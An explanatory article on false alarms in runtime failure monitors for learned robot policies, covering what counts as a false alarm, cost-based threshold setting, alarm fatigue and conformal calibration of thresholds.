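# False alarms, help requests and the operating cost of cautious robot monitors

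## What robot monitors detect and what counts as a false alarm

A robot monitor is software that watches a running robot and can stop it or call a person. Engineers add monitors because the program that chooses a robot's movements is increasingly a learned policy. This is a neural network, trained on examples of a task, that turns camera images and often an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. It can work well in conditions like those it was trained in and badly elsewhere. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for general-purpose learned policies, gives typical success rates of 80 to 90 percent on tasks the policy was trained on and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

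A robot monitor can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm by acting when nothing is wrong. A stricter monitor lets fewer dangerous situations through but causes more needless stops and questions, which cost money and tire the people who respond to them. To count false alarms, researchers must first define what the monitor should detect, and they have done so in at least three ways.

### Score, threshold and response

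Suppose, for example, that a household robot with one arm clears the table after dinner. Its maker tested and validated it for ceramic plates, mugs and steel cutlery. An episode is one attempt to clear the table, from start to finish.

The robot's monitor has three parts: a score, a threshold and a response. The monitor updates the score as the robot moves, and the score rises as things look less normal. When the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor responds by halting the robot or calling a person.

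In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that estimates what fraction of a task remains. It applies a linear formula, fitted to recordings of successful runs, to the policy's internal activations. During operation, the monitor compares this estimate with the fraction that should remain at that point. Suppose the table task usually takes 60 seconds. After 30 seconds, half the work should remain, so if the formula gives 0.8, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the monitor acts. The detection time is when the score first crosses the threshold.

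Other monitors keep this arrangement but use a different score. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two. The first is the statistical distance between the policy's current internal features and those it produced on its training data. The second measures disagreement between successive plans. The policy predicts a run of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy predicts again, so the plans overlap. In failing episodes, the overlapping parts tend to disagree. Raising the threshold on any of these scores reduces alarms but causes the monitor to miss more failures, so the right setting depends on how serious false alarms and missed failures are.

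### The four outcomes

Whatever the score, there are four ways for a monitor's decision to turn out.

| | The condition is present | The condition is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor acts** | Hit | False alarm (a false stop, if it halts the robot) |
| **The monitor does not act** | Miss | Correct silence |

The false-alarm rate, which papers usually call the false-positive rate, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases in which the condition was absent. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases in which it was present. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are true, and it is closer to the experience of a person who has to keep walking over to the robot. Precision can be poor even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one dinner in a hundred goes wrong, a monitor that never misses and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent will raise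 about five false alarms for each true one.

Every cell of the table depends on the word "condition", and this is where monitors differ.

### Three conditions a monitor may have to detect

An *out-of-domain condition* is a situation for which the maker has not validated the robot. A glass cup is one for the table-clearing robot, even if the robot clears it without breaking it. Researchers more often use the term *out-of-distribution input*, which means an input unlike the training data. The two terms are similar but not equivalent, because a maker could train a policy on glasses and never validate it on them.

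A *coming task failure* depends on what the robot is about to do. The detector in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) predicts at each moment whether the policy will fail if it continues for the remaining time. Such a failure can happen even when nothing in the scene is unusual, such as when a robot drops a familiar mug.

An *ambiguous instruction* is a problem with the request itself. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model lists possible next steps, the system keeps those in which the model's confidence is high enough, and the robot asks a person to choose if more than one is left. For its own test instructions, *CATWAY* (2026) defines a clear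 instruction as one with exactly one referent and one admissible sequence of skills, and an ambiguous instruction as one with two or more admissible readings that lead to different actions. The verb can also be ambiguous. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) gives the example "deal with the cup", which might mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

A robot may ask for help because an instruction is ambiguous or because it lacks the skill to carry it out, and the two are easy to confuse. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes a robot can carry out any plan once someone has chosen it. Telling a robot "the blue mug" doesn't help if it cannot grip the blue mug. The robot needs more training in that case, so the paper's framework chooses among executing, asking for clarification and retraining.

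### The glass cup

Suppose somebody leaves a glass cup on the table and tells the robot to clear everything away. The monitor's score jumps and the robot stops, although it would have put the glass in the rack unharmed. The alarm correctly signals that the glass is outside the robot's domain, but it is a false alarm if it is meant to predict failure or detect unclear instructions.

The same alarm can be correct or false depending on what the monitor is meant to detect. If the robot stops just as an ordinary mug begins to slip, the alarm is correct for a monitor meant to predict failure, but false for one meant to detect situations outside the robot's domain. Suppose instead that there are two ordinary mugs and the user says "put my mug away". If the robot asks which one when it would have guessed correctly, the question is a correct detection of ambiguity but a false alarm about failure.

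Cases like the glass cup are common in experiments. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested the OpenVLA policy on ten simulated tabletop tasks, including 1,400 episodes with changed conditions, such as different lighting, camera, object layout or instruction wording. The robot still succeeded in 751 of them. Failure rates ranged from 27.5 percent with changed layouts to 77.5 percent with changed cameras. A detector that used only the opening image and the instruction flagged 1,184 of the changed episodes, along with 6.2 percent of 500 unchanged ones. Of the 216 changed episodes it did not flag, 45 ended in failure. It therefore flagged 604 changed episodes that failed and 580 that succeeded. Those 580 flags are correct if the detector is meant to detect changed conditions, but false alarms if it is meant to predict failure.

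| Condition scored | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions (all 1,900 starts) | 1,184 | 216 | 31 | 469 |
| Task failure (the 1,400 changed episodes) | 604 | 45 | 580 | 171 |

This monitor has a false-alarm rate of 6 percent as a detector of changed conditions. Its rate as a detector of failure is 77 percent on the changed episodes, because it flagged 580 of the 751 in which the robot was going to succeed. The second rate excludes unchanged episodes, so the gap would be smaller, though still present, in a home where most dinners look alike.

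Agia and colleagues had two mobile robots close a box, then varied the box's size and proportions until the policy succeeded only 41 percent of the time. Three detectors that compared the scene with earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every changed episode, including the successful ones. With familiar boxes, they had raised no alarm in 95 to 98 percent of successful episodes. Agia and colleagues conclude that such detectors confuse an unusual scene with a failing policy. That is a fair criticism if the detectors are meant to detect failure, but a domain monitor, which is meant to detect unfamiliar conditions, should raise an alarm in every changed episode. Their own detector, which measures how far successive plans diverge, caught 99 percent of the failures with changed boxes and raised no alarm in 93 percent of the successes. It would therefore make a poor domain monitor, since it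 missed nearly two in five of the unfamiliar boxes.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should be judged by how well they detect the model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, partly because excellent results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can create a false impression of safety. Models also err on familiar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a classifier often gets even some of its own training examples wrong. When Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran their robot policy with unaltered camera images, it failed in 43 of 100 episodes. A perfect detector of altered images would have raised no alarm in any of those 43. *SAFE* also objects that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive for a policy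 meant to take on new tasks.

These are good objections to treating unfamiliarity as a sign of failure, but they are weaker against domain monitoring itself. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes out-of-distribution situations as ones in which a policy's behaviour becomes unreliable and hard to predict. The maker who stops the robot at the glass does so because there is too little evidence of how the robot will behave, and doesn't need to predict that the glass will break. Domain alarms are also easier to check. After a stop, anyone can look up whether a glass cup was on the list of validated objects, but nobody can check whether the robot would have dropped it. Researchers can call an alarm false about the outcome only because they let the robot carry on and saw it succeed. A maker needs a domain monitor if it has promised that the robot handles only what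 it was tested on, and a failure monitor if it has promised few broken dishes.

### Reading a published false-positive rate

Papers on learned policies mostly use task success as the ground truth. *SAFE* labels each episode by whether the robot accomplished the task, and counts a false positive if the monitor raises a flag at any time during a successful one. Bhardwaj and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the probability that the monitor fires given that the task succeeds. A rate of 5 percent in such a paper means the monitor fired in one of every twenty successful episodes. A buyer can't learn from this rate how often the robot will stop at things it was validated for. Measuring that would require labeling each episode as inside or outside the validated domain.

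Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, sort episodes by success or failure and by familiar or altered conditions. They argue that the hard part is telling successes in altered conditions from failures in familiar ones. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also highly uncertain. In one comparison, this rule caught 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 percent of successes. Acting on either sign alone caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95 percent of successes.

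The false alarm rate also depends on how alarms are counted. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues updated a risk score throughout each changed episode. Among episodes that eventually succeeded, 50.73 percent had crossed the threshold at least once by the sixtieth action, but only 12.52 percent were above it at that action. If the robot halts at the first crossing, the larger figure applies. Mahato and Ren's probe ranked the steps just before failure almost perfectly, scoring 0.972, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At the threshold they chose, it still started 3.32 warnings per "clean" episode. "Clean" describes the camera image, not the outcome, so some of those warnings may have come before real failures.

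### Stopping the robot and asking a person

An automatic stop protects the user even when they are asleep or out of the house. But it can leave a table half-cleared, and someone has to restart the robot. Stopping is also only as safe as the position in which the robot stops, since an arm may halt while holding a full glass.

A help request can keep the task going, but it prevents harm only if someone answers correctly and in time. Ren and colleagues prove that their robot will complete tasks at a rate the user chooses, but the proof assumes that the person picks the right option if it is on the list and halts the robot if it is not. If a user taps "yes" without looking, the robot can put the metal bowl in the microwave even though the monitor correctly triggered a help request. It makes sense to record this as a hit for the monitor and an error by the person, because a stricter threshold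 would not prevent it.

The time available limits how a robot can respond to a failure. Agia and colleagues divide failures into erratic behaviour, which may knock things over and must be caught quickly, and slow lack of progress, which can wait. They use a vision-language model to detect lack of progress, and it took 14 seconds on average to reply over the network. A person in another room may be no faster, so the robot has to hold still while it waits for an answer in any situation that could turn dangerous. A false help request therefore wastes both the robot's time and the person's.

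### A hazard that passes and an alarm that comes late

A false alarm is one raised when the condition the monitor is meant to detect is absent. Suppose a child reaches across the table, the robot stops, and two seconds later the child has gone. Someone who looks a minute afterwards sees an empty table and a needless stop, but the stop counts as a hit because the child was there when the monitor acted. Judging a stop by what happened next would be a mistake for any monitor that guards against harm, since a successful stop prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed.

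Monitors that predict task failure have to be judged by a different rule, based on whether the task fails, but this can produce odd results. In one episode that Zhu and colleagues examined, the robot paused briefly while grasping under changed lighting. The risk score at the sixtieth action was 51.59 percent, just over the 50 percent threshold. The robot then secured the object and finished the task, so the alarm counted as a false positive, even though the robot may well have had real difficulty at that moment and recovered.

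An alarm can also come after the glass has already broken. Agia and colleagues count a true positive if the warning comes at any point in a failed episode, and report the detection time separately, so even this late alarm counts as a true positive. Römer and colleagues object that a monitor could score well on accuracy by always waiting until the last moment. They propose giving a correct alarm less credit the later it comes, from full credit at the start of the episode to none at the end. This helps, but it measures lateness relative to the length of the episode, not to when the damage happens. If the glass breaks 40 percent of the way through and the alarm follows at 50 percent, the monitor still earns half the credit. Mahato and Ren label a step as positive only if it falls within a short window leading up to the logged failure.

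For a monitor meant to prevent breakage, the alarm over the broken glass is a miss because it came too late. It is not a false alarm either, since the glass did break and it is still useful to stop the arm before it sweeps the pieces onto the floor. The alarm is best recorded as both a miss for not predicting the break and a hit for detecting it afterward.

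## Where to set the threshold when misses and false stops cost different amounts

Once a maker has decided what its monitor should detect, it has to choose the score at which the monitor acts. It can use signal detection theory to balance misses against false stops. Engineers developed the theory for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors have since applied it to many kinds of yes-or-no decision.

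### The detection curve

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) introduces the theory with an eye test. Glaucoma tends to raise the pressure inside the eye, but the pressures of healthy and diseased eyes overlap. In the paper's illustration, they range from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at or above any cutoff between 10 and 40, such as 30, will miss some diseased eyes and flag some healthy ones.

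A robot monitor's scores for dangerous and harmless cases overlap in the same way. Its detection rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it acts, or one minus the miss rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs steeply at first, then flattens because the remaining dangerous cases are harder to tell from harmless ones.

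Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along this curve. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent might find 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flag 20 percent of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 percent might raise those figures to 95 and 50 percent. The radiologist would then miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, without having become any better at reading mammograms.

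A better detector catches more true cases at every false-alarm rate. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read mammograms with a checklist of visual features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, they found 80 percent of cancers, up from 67 percent without these aids. They could instead have kept finding 67 percent and cut the false-alarm rate to 8 percent.

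*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for robots, comparing a monitor that keeps learning after deployment with a frozen version. In an exploratory analysis of simulated tasks, the learning monitor gave an early warning in 48 percent of failing episodes, against 39 percent for the frozen one. It also raised fewer early false alarms, 7.3 percent against 9.0 percent. Lowering the frozen monitor's threshold could have given more early warnings, but only with more false alarms.

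Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. But the area averages over all thresholds, and a robot runs at only one. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly equal areas for two versions of a monitor, 0.991 and 0.988, yet the first raised half as many false alarms as the second.

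The area can also be high for a score that detects failures late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found that a score that only measured elapsed time achieved a perfect area of 1. Every failed episode in their data ran until the time limit, so elapsed time could identify all the failures, but only after most of the allowed time had passed.

### The cost rule

Suppose a false stop costs $2, mostly a few minutes of someone's time, and a miss costs $500 on average. Call the situation dangerous if the condition the monitor is meant to detect is present, and let p be the probability of danger given the current score. Continuing costs p × 500 dollars on average. Stopping costs (1 − p) × 2 dollars, because the stop is wasted only if nothing is wrong. Stopping is therefore cheaper when:

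p / (1 − p) > cost of a false stop / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of danger, and the right side is 2/500, or 1 to 250. The robot should stop whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 251, about 0.4 percent. Alarms right at this threshold break even, although about 250 of them are false for each true one.

The figure of 250 false alarms per true one applies only to alarms whose scores barely cross the threshold. Alarms with higher scores are more likely to be true, so the average across all alarms should be lower. If a monitor averages 250 false alarms per true one, its threshold is already too low, because the ratio for its lowest-scoring alarms must be higher than that.

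The rule assumes that stopping prevents the harm and costs nothing when the danger is real. If a $500 accident still costs $300 after a stop, the stop saves only $200, and stopping is worthwhile only if the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100. The cost of a miss must also be averaged over all dangerous situations, including the ones that end well. Zhu and colleagues' robot, for example, succeeded in more than half of its episodes under changed conditions. If one in ten ignored glass cups breaks, an average cost of $500 per miss means each breakage costs $5,000.

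Most monitors produce a score and not a probability, so the maker needs two more quantities to apply the rule. The base rate is how often danger occurs. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given score is in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. Multiplying the base odds of danger by the likelihood ratio gives the odds at that moment, so the rule becomes:

likelihood ratio > odds against danger × (cost of a false stop / cost of a miss)

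Swets and colleagues give a fuller version that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. It also includes the benefits of correct decisions. They point out that the likelihood ratio at a threshold equals the slope of the detection curve there. So if the right side equals 2, the maker should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least two more points of detection.

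Robotics papers often take the simpler approach of fixing the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and reporting how many failures the monitor catches. Swets and colleagues consider fixing the rate reasonable when someone can say which rate is tolerable. But 5 percent might be far too high or needlessly low, depending on the robot.

### A safer robot makes the same monitor look worse

Suppose a fleet of table-clearing robots runs 200 episodes a day, with a monitor that detects 90 percent of out-of-domain episodes and raises false alarms in 5 percent of the others. This would be a good monitor. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested five failure monitors in simulation at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the monitors caught between 8 and 37 percent of failures by halfway through the episode and between 33 and 77 percent by the end.

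The table shows what happens if the maker validates the robot on more objects, so that the share of out-of-domain episodes falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The costs are still $2 and $500.

| Per day | 2% out of domain | 0.2% out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain episodes | 4 | 0.4 |
| True alarms | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| False alarms | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Alarm precision | 27% | 3.5% |
| Cost of errors without the monitor | $2,000 | $200 |
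| Cost of errors with the monitor | $220 | $40 |

The monitor still tells the two kinds of episode apart as well as it did before, but it seems broken to the people who respond to its alarms. They still get ten false alarms a day, while true ones arrive about every three days. They used to find a real problem behind about one alarm in four, and now they find one behind about one in 29.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system's warnings are mostly false.

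A monitor with poor precision can still be worth running. At 3.5 percent precision, this one raises about 28 false alarms for each true one, but it still saves $160 a day because the break-even point is 250 false alarms for each true one. Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide than precision. At the lower base rate, a monitor that never acts is right in 99.8 percent of episodes, while this one is right in 95 percent.

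The best threshold does change, however. Suppose the maker can choose among three points on the monitor's detection curve:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Daily cost at 2% | Daily cost at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | $604 | $64 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | $220 | $40 |
| Low | 98% | 25% | $138 | $104 |

The low threshold costs least when 2 percent of episodes are out of domain, and the middle one costs least at 0.2 percent. The slope formula gives the same result, since the required likelihood ratio rises from about 0.2 to about 2 as the rate falls. A maker that improves its robot should therefore raise the threshold somewhat, even if it still thinks an accident would be just as bad. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same argument about scientific inference. They argue that nobody can set the amount of evidence a scientist should demand without base rates,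 even if it should also depend on the seriousness of an error, as philosophers often hold.

A maker could leave the setting to the user, who knows best how annoying the stops are. Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that this helps only if users have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. A household is unlikely to have that information. If the robot clears the table three times a day, with the monitor at the middle threshold and a base rate of 0.2 percent, the family will see a false stop about once a week and a miss about once every four and a half years. Anyone who adjusts the threshold based on that experience will raise it too far.

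### When a false stop costs more than a miss

The $2 and $500 figures make false stops look almost free. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied the opposite case, where a false stop is worse than a miss. They simulated robots whose failures only wasted time. When the monitor raised an alarm, it ended the attempt, reset the scene and started again. They counted a reset as 1 unit and the running time of a typical successful episode as 0.1.

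A monitor breaks even under these conditions when the time it saves on failures equals what it wastes on successes. If p is now the share of episodes that fail, the break-even false-alarm rate is:

p / (1 − p) × detection rate × (saving per detected failure / cost of a false stop)

One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had stopped making progress. With a policy that failed in 13.7 percent of episodes, it caught 88 percent of the failures, but on average only after 133 of the 220 steps. Stopping at that point saved about 0.09 of a reset, while a false stop cost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets because the robot had to be reset and repeat the whole task. The monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01 percent. Its actual rate was 7.25 percent, so the robot would have been cheaper to run with no monitor.

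This monitor lost money even though about two in three of its alarms were true, because a false stop costs 14 times as much as a detected failure saves. The table-clearing monitor saves money when only one alarm in 29 is true, because a false stop there costs 1/250 of what a detected failure saves.

With the two policies that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mainly studied, even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would cost more than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2 to 3.3 percent of successful episodes. When they chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response had a threshold so high that they never raised an alarm in testing. Monitors did better when failure was common. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34 percent of episodes, one monitor cost slightly less than using none.

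These results show how much depends on the response to an alarm. When the robot froze, backed away and tried again instead of resetting the scene, the extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. But the results don't justify removing monitors from kitchens. All 262 failures were timeouts in simulation, and the researchers chose the costs themselves. If some of the failures had been dropped glasses, stopping would have saved far more.

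### Decisions, episodes and shifts

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. A monitor that decides 10 times a second makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If 0.1 percent of them are false alarms, the score wrongly crosses the threshold 288 times, or once every 100 seconds on average. A buyer who reads "0.1 percent" may expect far fewer alarms.

A low false alarm rate per decision also becomes a high rate per episode. A one-minute episode contains 600 decisions. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45 percent. To keep the rate per episode at 5 percent, the rate per decision would have to be about 1 in 11,700.

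Real decisions are far from independent, so 288 is an upper limit. Camera frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever raised the score in one usually raises it in the next. Some scores also average over recent frames, which makes neighbouring decisions even more correlated. If sunlight on a plate keeps the score above the threshold for two seconds, the monitor makes 20 false decisions but causes only one stop. If all the false decisions came in runs of that length, the shift would have about 14 false alarms instead of 288.

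Alarms cluster over longer periods too. The learning monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* raised false alarms in 8 to 9 percent of successful episodes across its simulated test suites, but in 19 to 37 percent under what the paper calls compound drift, when failures also cluster. Over 200 successful episodes, the count would rise from about 17 false alarms to between 38 and 74. A monthly average would hide the days with the most alarms, when the people responding are busiest.

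One remedy is to control the false-alarm rate over a whole episode. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence about a learned safety condition as the robot moves. If the condition holds, the chance of any alarm during the episode stays below a limit the maker chooses, however many times the monitor checks. Such limits tend to delay warnings. Römer and colleagues found that using conformal prediction to set thresholds that cap false alarms across an episode led to far fewer false alarms but much later failure predictions.

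Another remedy is a persistence filter, which raises an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for several decisions in a row. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor requires a fixed number of consecutive frames, three in their illustration, so that a single noisy frame can't trigger an alarm. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) calculates that if false triggers are roughly independent, requiring K in a row reduces the false-alarm rate from α to about α^K and adds a delay of at least K − 1 decisions.

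Requiring three alarms in a row removes isolated flickers but not the false alarms caused by the sunlight, which last for 20 decisions. The filter adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, and it would cut a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent to one in a billion only if the errors were independent. Filtering out the sunlight would take a delay of about two seconds, and a mug falls from a table to the floor in about 0.4. A two-second delay is acceptable for noticing that a robot is stuck, but too long for catching a slip.

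A filter can also hide short events that matter. The monitor in *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for safety in robotic manipulation, reports a forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 frames, so brief incidental touches don't count as violations. This is much less sensible when the gripper brushes a hot pan or someone's hand than when it brushes a bowl.

Hospitals have used the same two controls on a large scale. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes an analysis of more than 150,000 hours of patient monitoring. Lowering the blood oxygen threshold from 88 to 80 percent reduced alarms by 88 percent, and adding a 15-second delay removed 71 percent of the rest. Together, the two changes would eliminate about 97 percent of alarms. But these figures include alarms of every kind, so we can't tell from them how many of the eliminated alarms were true.

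### "When in doubt, stop"

Many people would object to all this arithmetic. A stopped robot can't drop anything, the objection goes, so a monitor in any doubt should stop it. The argument has at least four premises:

1. Stopping is safe.
2. A false stop is cheap.
3. Its cost doesn't grow with the number of false stops.
4. People respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first.

A maker can test the first premise by stopping the robot in many different positions, such as while it holds a pan over a lit stove, and checking what happens. More active responses need testing too. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests with a weakened policy, 50 of 51 failing episodes contained a moment from which the policy was likely enough to succeed if it carried on. With the scripted recovery, the number fell to 43.

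A $2 false stop is clearly cheap compared with a $500 miss, but in the reset experiments, false stops cost more than the failures they were meant to cut short.

The cost rule also assumes, less plausibly, that every false stop costs the same. One person can deal with only so many at once, and a stop that comes while they are busy leaves a second robot waiting. Suppose each false stop costs $2 plus 10 cents for every false stop that day. At ten stops a day, one more adds about $4 to the total, because it also makes the others more expensive. At a hundred a day, it adds about $22. Adding more alarms then saves money only if they include fewer than about 23 false ones for each true one, compared with 250 if every false stop cost $2.

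Lowering the threshold can make a robot less safe if the extra false alarms make people less likely to respond properly. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore automated advice. They cite Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of dangers and people respond properly to 95 percent of its alarms, so together they handle about 86 percent of dangers. If a lower threshold raises detection to 98 percent but the extra false alarms cut proper responses to 80 percent, they handle only about 78 percent.

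An automatic stop is only partly protected from this problem, because the person who restarts the robot can do so without looking.

How much these objections matter depends on how severe the possible harm is. *Monitoring Approach Determined by Domain Features* (2003), a paper on supervising robot teams, cites a finding that 86 percent of alarms in a pediatric intensive care unit were false, and comments that such a rate would probably make a monitor useless in fast-paced operations. That is only about six false alarms for each true one. If a miss could kill a child, a far worse ratio would be acceptable under the cost rule, provided that nurses kept responding. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the fourth premise, and a maker can't settle it by pointing out how terrible a miss would be.

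The case for stopping when in doubt is still strong, because the harm from a miss may be irreversible and its severity unknown. Someone can restart the robot after a false stop and lose only a few minutes, but nobody can undo a crushed finger. Stopping also lets someone who knows more decide whether to continue, which is useful even when the robot was probably fine.

The cost of a miss is also usually a guess. If 99 misses in 100 cost $50 and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,000, and almost all of it comes from an event the maker may never have observed. A maker that estimated the cost from its first few dozen misses would probably get $50 and set its threshold about 200 times too high, measured in odds.

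The earlier example shows why it makes sense to risk setting the threshold too low rather than too high. At a base rate of 0.2 percent, the low threshold costs $64 a day more than the middle one if a miss costs $500, but saves $1,520 a day if a miss costs $50,000. Even if all 200 episodes ended in false stops, at $2 each they would cost only $400 a day, while the cost of misses has no such limit.

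This is a good reason to start with a low threshold on a new robot that works around people, when the maker has few records and the worst outcomes are severe. It doesn't justify lowering the threshold indefinitely. The $400 ceiling leaves out the value of the work lost when the robot stops in every episode and clears no tables. The ceiling also assumes that the monitor stays switched on. If an owner gets tired of the stops and disables the monitor, it will miss every danger from then on, including the rare one that justified the low threshold.

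## Calibrating a monitor to a chosen false-alarm rate

The cost rule requires figures for the harm of a miss and how often danger occurs, and the maker of a new robot may have neither. The maker can instead choose a false-alarm rate that its customers will tolerate, such as 5 percent of normal episodes, and look for the threshold that gives this rate. Conformal prediction finds such a threshold from past examples. It works with any score, even a bad one, and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. But it limits false alarms only in episodes like the ones the maker collected, and it doesn't limit misses.

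### From successful episodes to a threshold

Suppose the maker of the table-clearing robot wants its failure monitor to raise a false alarm in at most 5 percent of successful episodes. It would take four steps:

1. Collect n successful episodes that it didn't use to train the policy or the monitor.
2. Record the highest score the monitor reached in each one.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate.
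4. Set the threshold at that score, so that the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score goes higher.

With 99 successful episodes and α at 5 percent, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the robot then clears one more table successfully, and this episode is of the same kind as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 percent.

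The "+ 1" accounts for the new episode, and it matters most when there are few old ones. With 20 old episodes, taking 95 percent of 20 would set the threshold at the 19th lowest score, which a new successful episode would exceed 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time. Adding 1 moves the threshold to the 20th lowest score, which a new successful episode would exceed 1 time in 21, or about 4.8 percent of the time.

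Old and new episodes are "of the same kind" if they are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have happened in any order. A gripper that wears out over the months breaks this assumption because later episodes differ from earlier ones. Reusing data can break it too. *SAFE* chose its detector's settings with the same held-out episodes that it later used to set its threshold. Settings that separate successes from failures well in those episodes will probably give those successes slightly lower scores than new successes would get, which would make the threshold slightly too low.

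### A threshold that changes during the episode

Many scores rise or fall over an episode even when the robot is working normally. One of the two detectors in *SAFE* sums its scores from each step, so the total can only grow. A single threshold for the whole episode would have to be high enough to avoid false alarms in the last seconds of a normal run, so it would miss problems in the first seconds.

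*SAFE* therefore uses a band that follows the usual course of the score. In outline, the maker computes the average score of successful episodes at each moment and the typical spread around it. For each calibration episode, the maker records the largest number of spreads by which the score exceeded the average, then takes the value at the corrected position among these numbers, as before. If that value is 2, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is more than two spreads above the average for that moment.

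Suppose the scores from the table-clearing robot's successful runs average 0.1 after 10 seconds, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.4 after 50 seconds, with a spread of 0.1. Thresholds set two spreads above the average are then 0.2 and 0.6, so a score of 0.3 triggers an alarm at 10 seconds but is normal at 50. The guarantee still covers the whole episode, because each episode contributed only its worst moment to the calibration. For the ranking argument to hold exactly, the averages and spreads should come from different episodes than the ones being ranked, so the band needs more data than a constant threshold.

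The band also assumes that successful episodes take about the same time. Ten seconds into a slow episode, the robot may have got only as far as it does in five seconds of a fast one. Seligmann and colleagues went back to constant thresholds for *VLA-FAIL* because episode lengths varied too much in some of their tasks, such as one with a drawer.

### What the guarantee covers

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee that if a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the chance of an alarm at any time during the run is at most α. They use the same kind of band as *SAFE* for a detector that learns which moments of a failed run were bad.

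The false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit misses, because failed episodes aren't used to set the threshold. A monitor that ignored the robot and drew a random number once per episode would still satisfy it. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, that monitor would raise an alarm in 5 percent of successful episodes and 5 percent of failed ones.

A real detector can come close to this. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, trained small networks on a policy's internal features, using irregularities in its planned movements and a few hand-labeled episodes. On new tasks, one version separated failed from successful runs of the OpenVLA policy with an area under the detection curve of 0.503, barely better than guessing. Conformal prediction could still hold such a detector to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but the detector would catch few failures.

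The promise also doesn't cover how likely an alarm is to be correct. *SAFE* states that when the score leaves the band, "we can declare a failure with nominal confidence 1−α". With α at 0.05, the 95 percent describes how often successful runs stay inside the band, not the chance that the robot is failing when the alarm goes off. That chance also depends on the base rate of failure.

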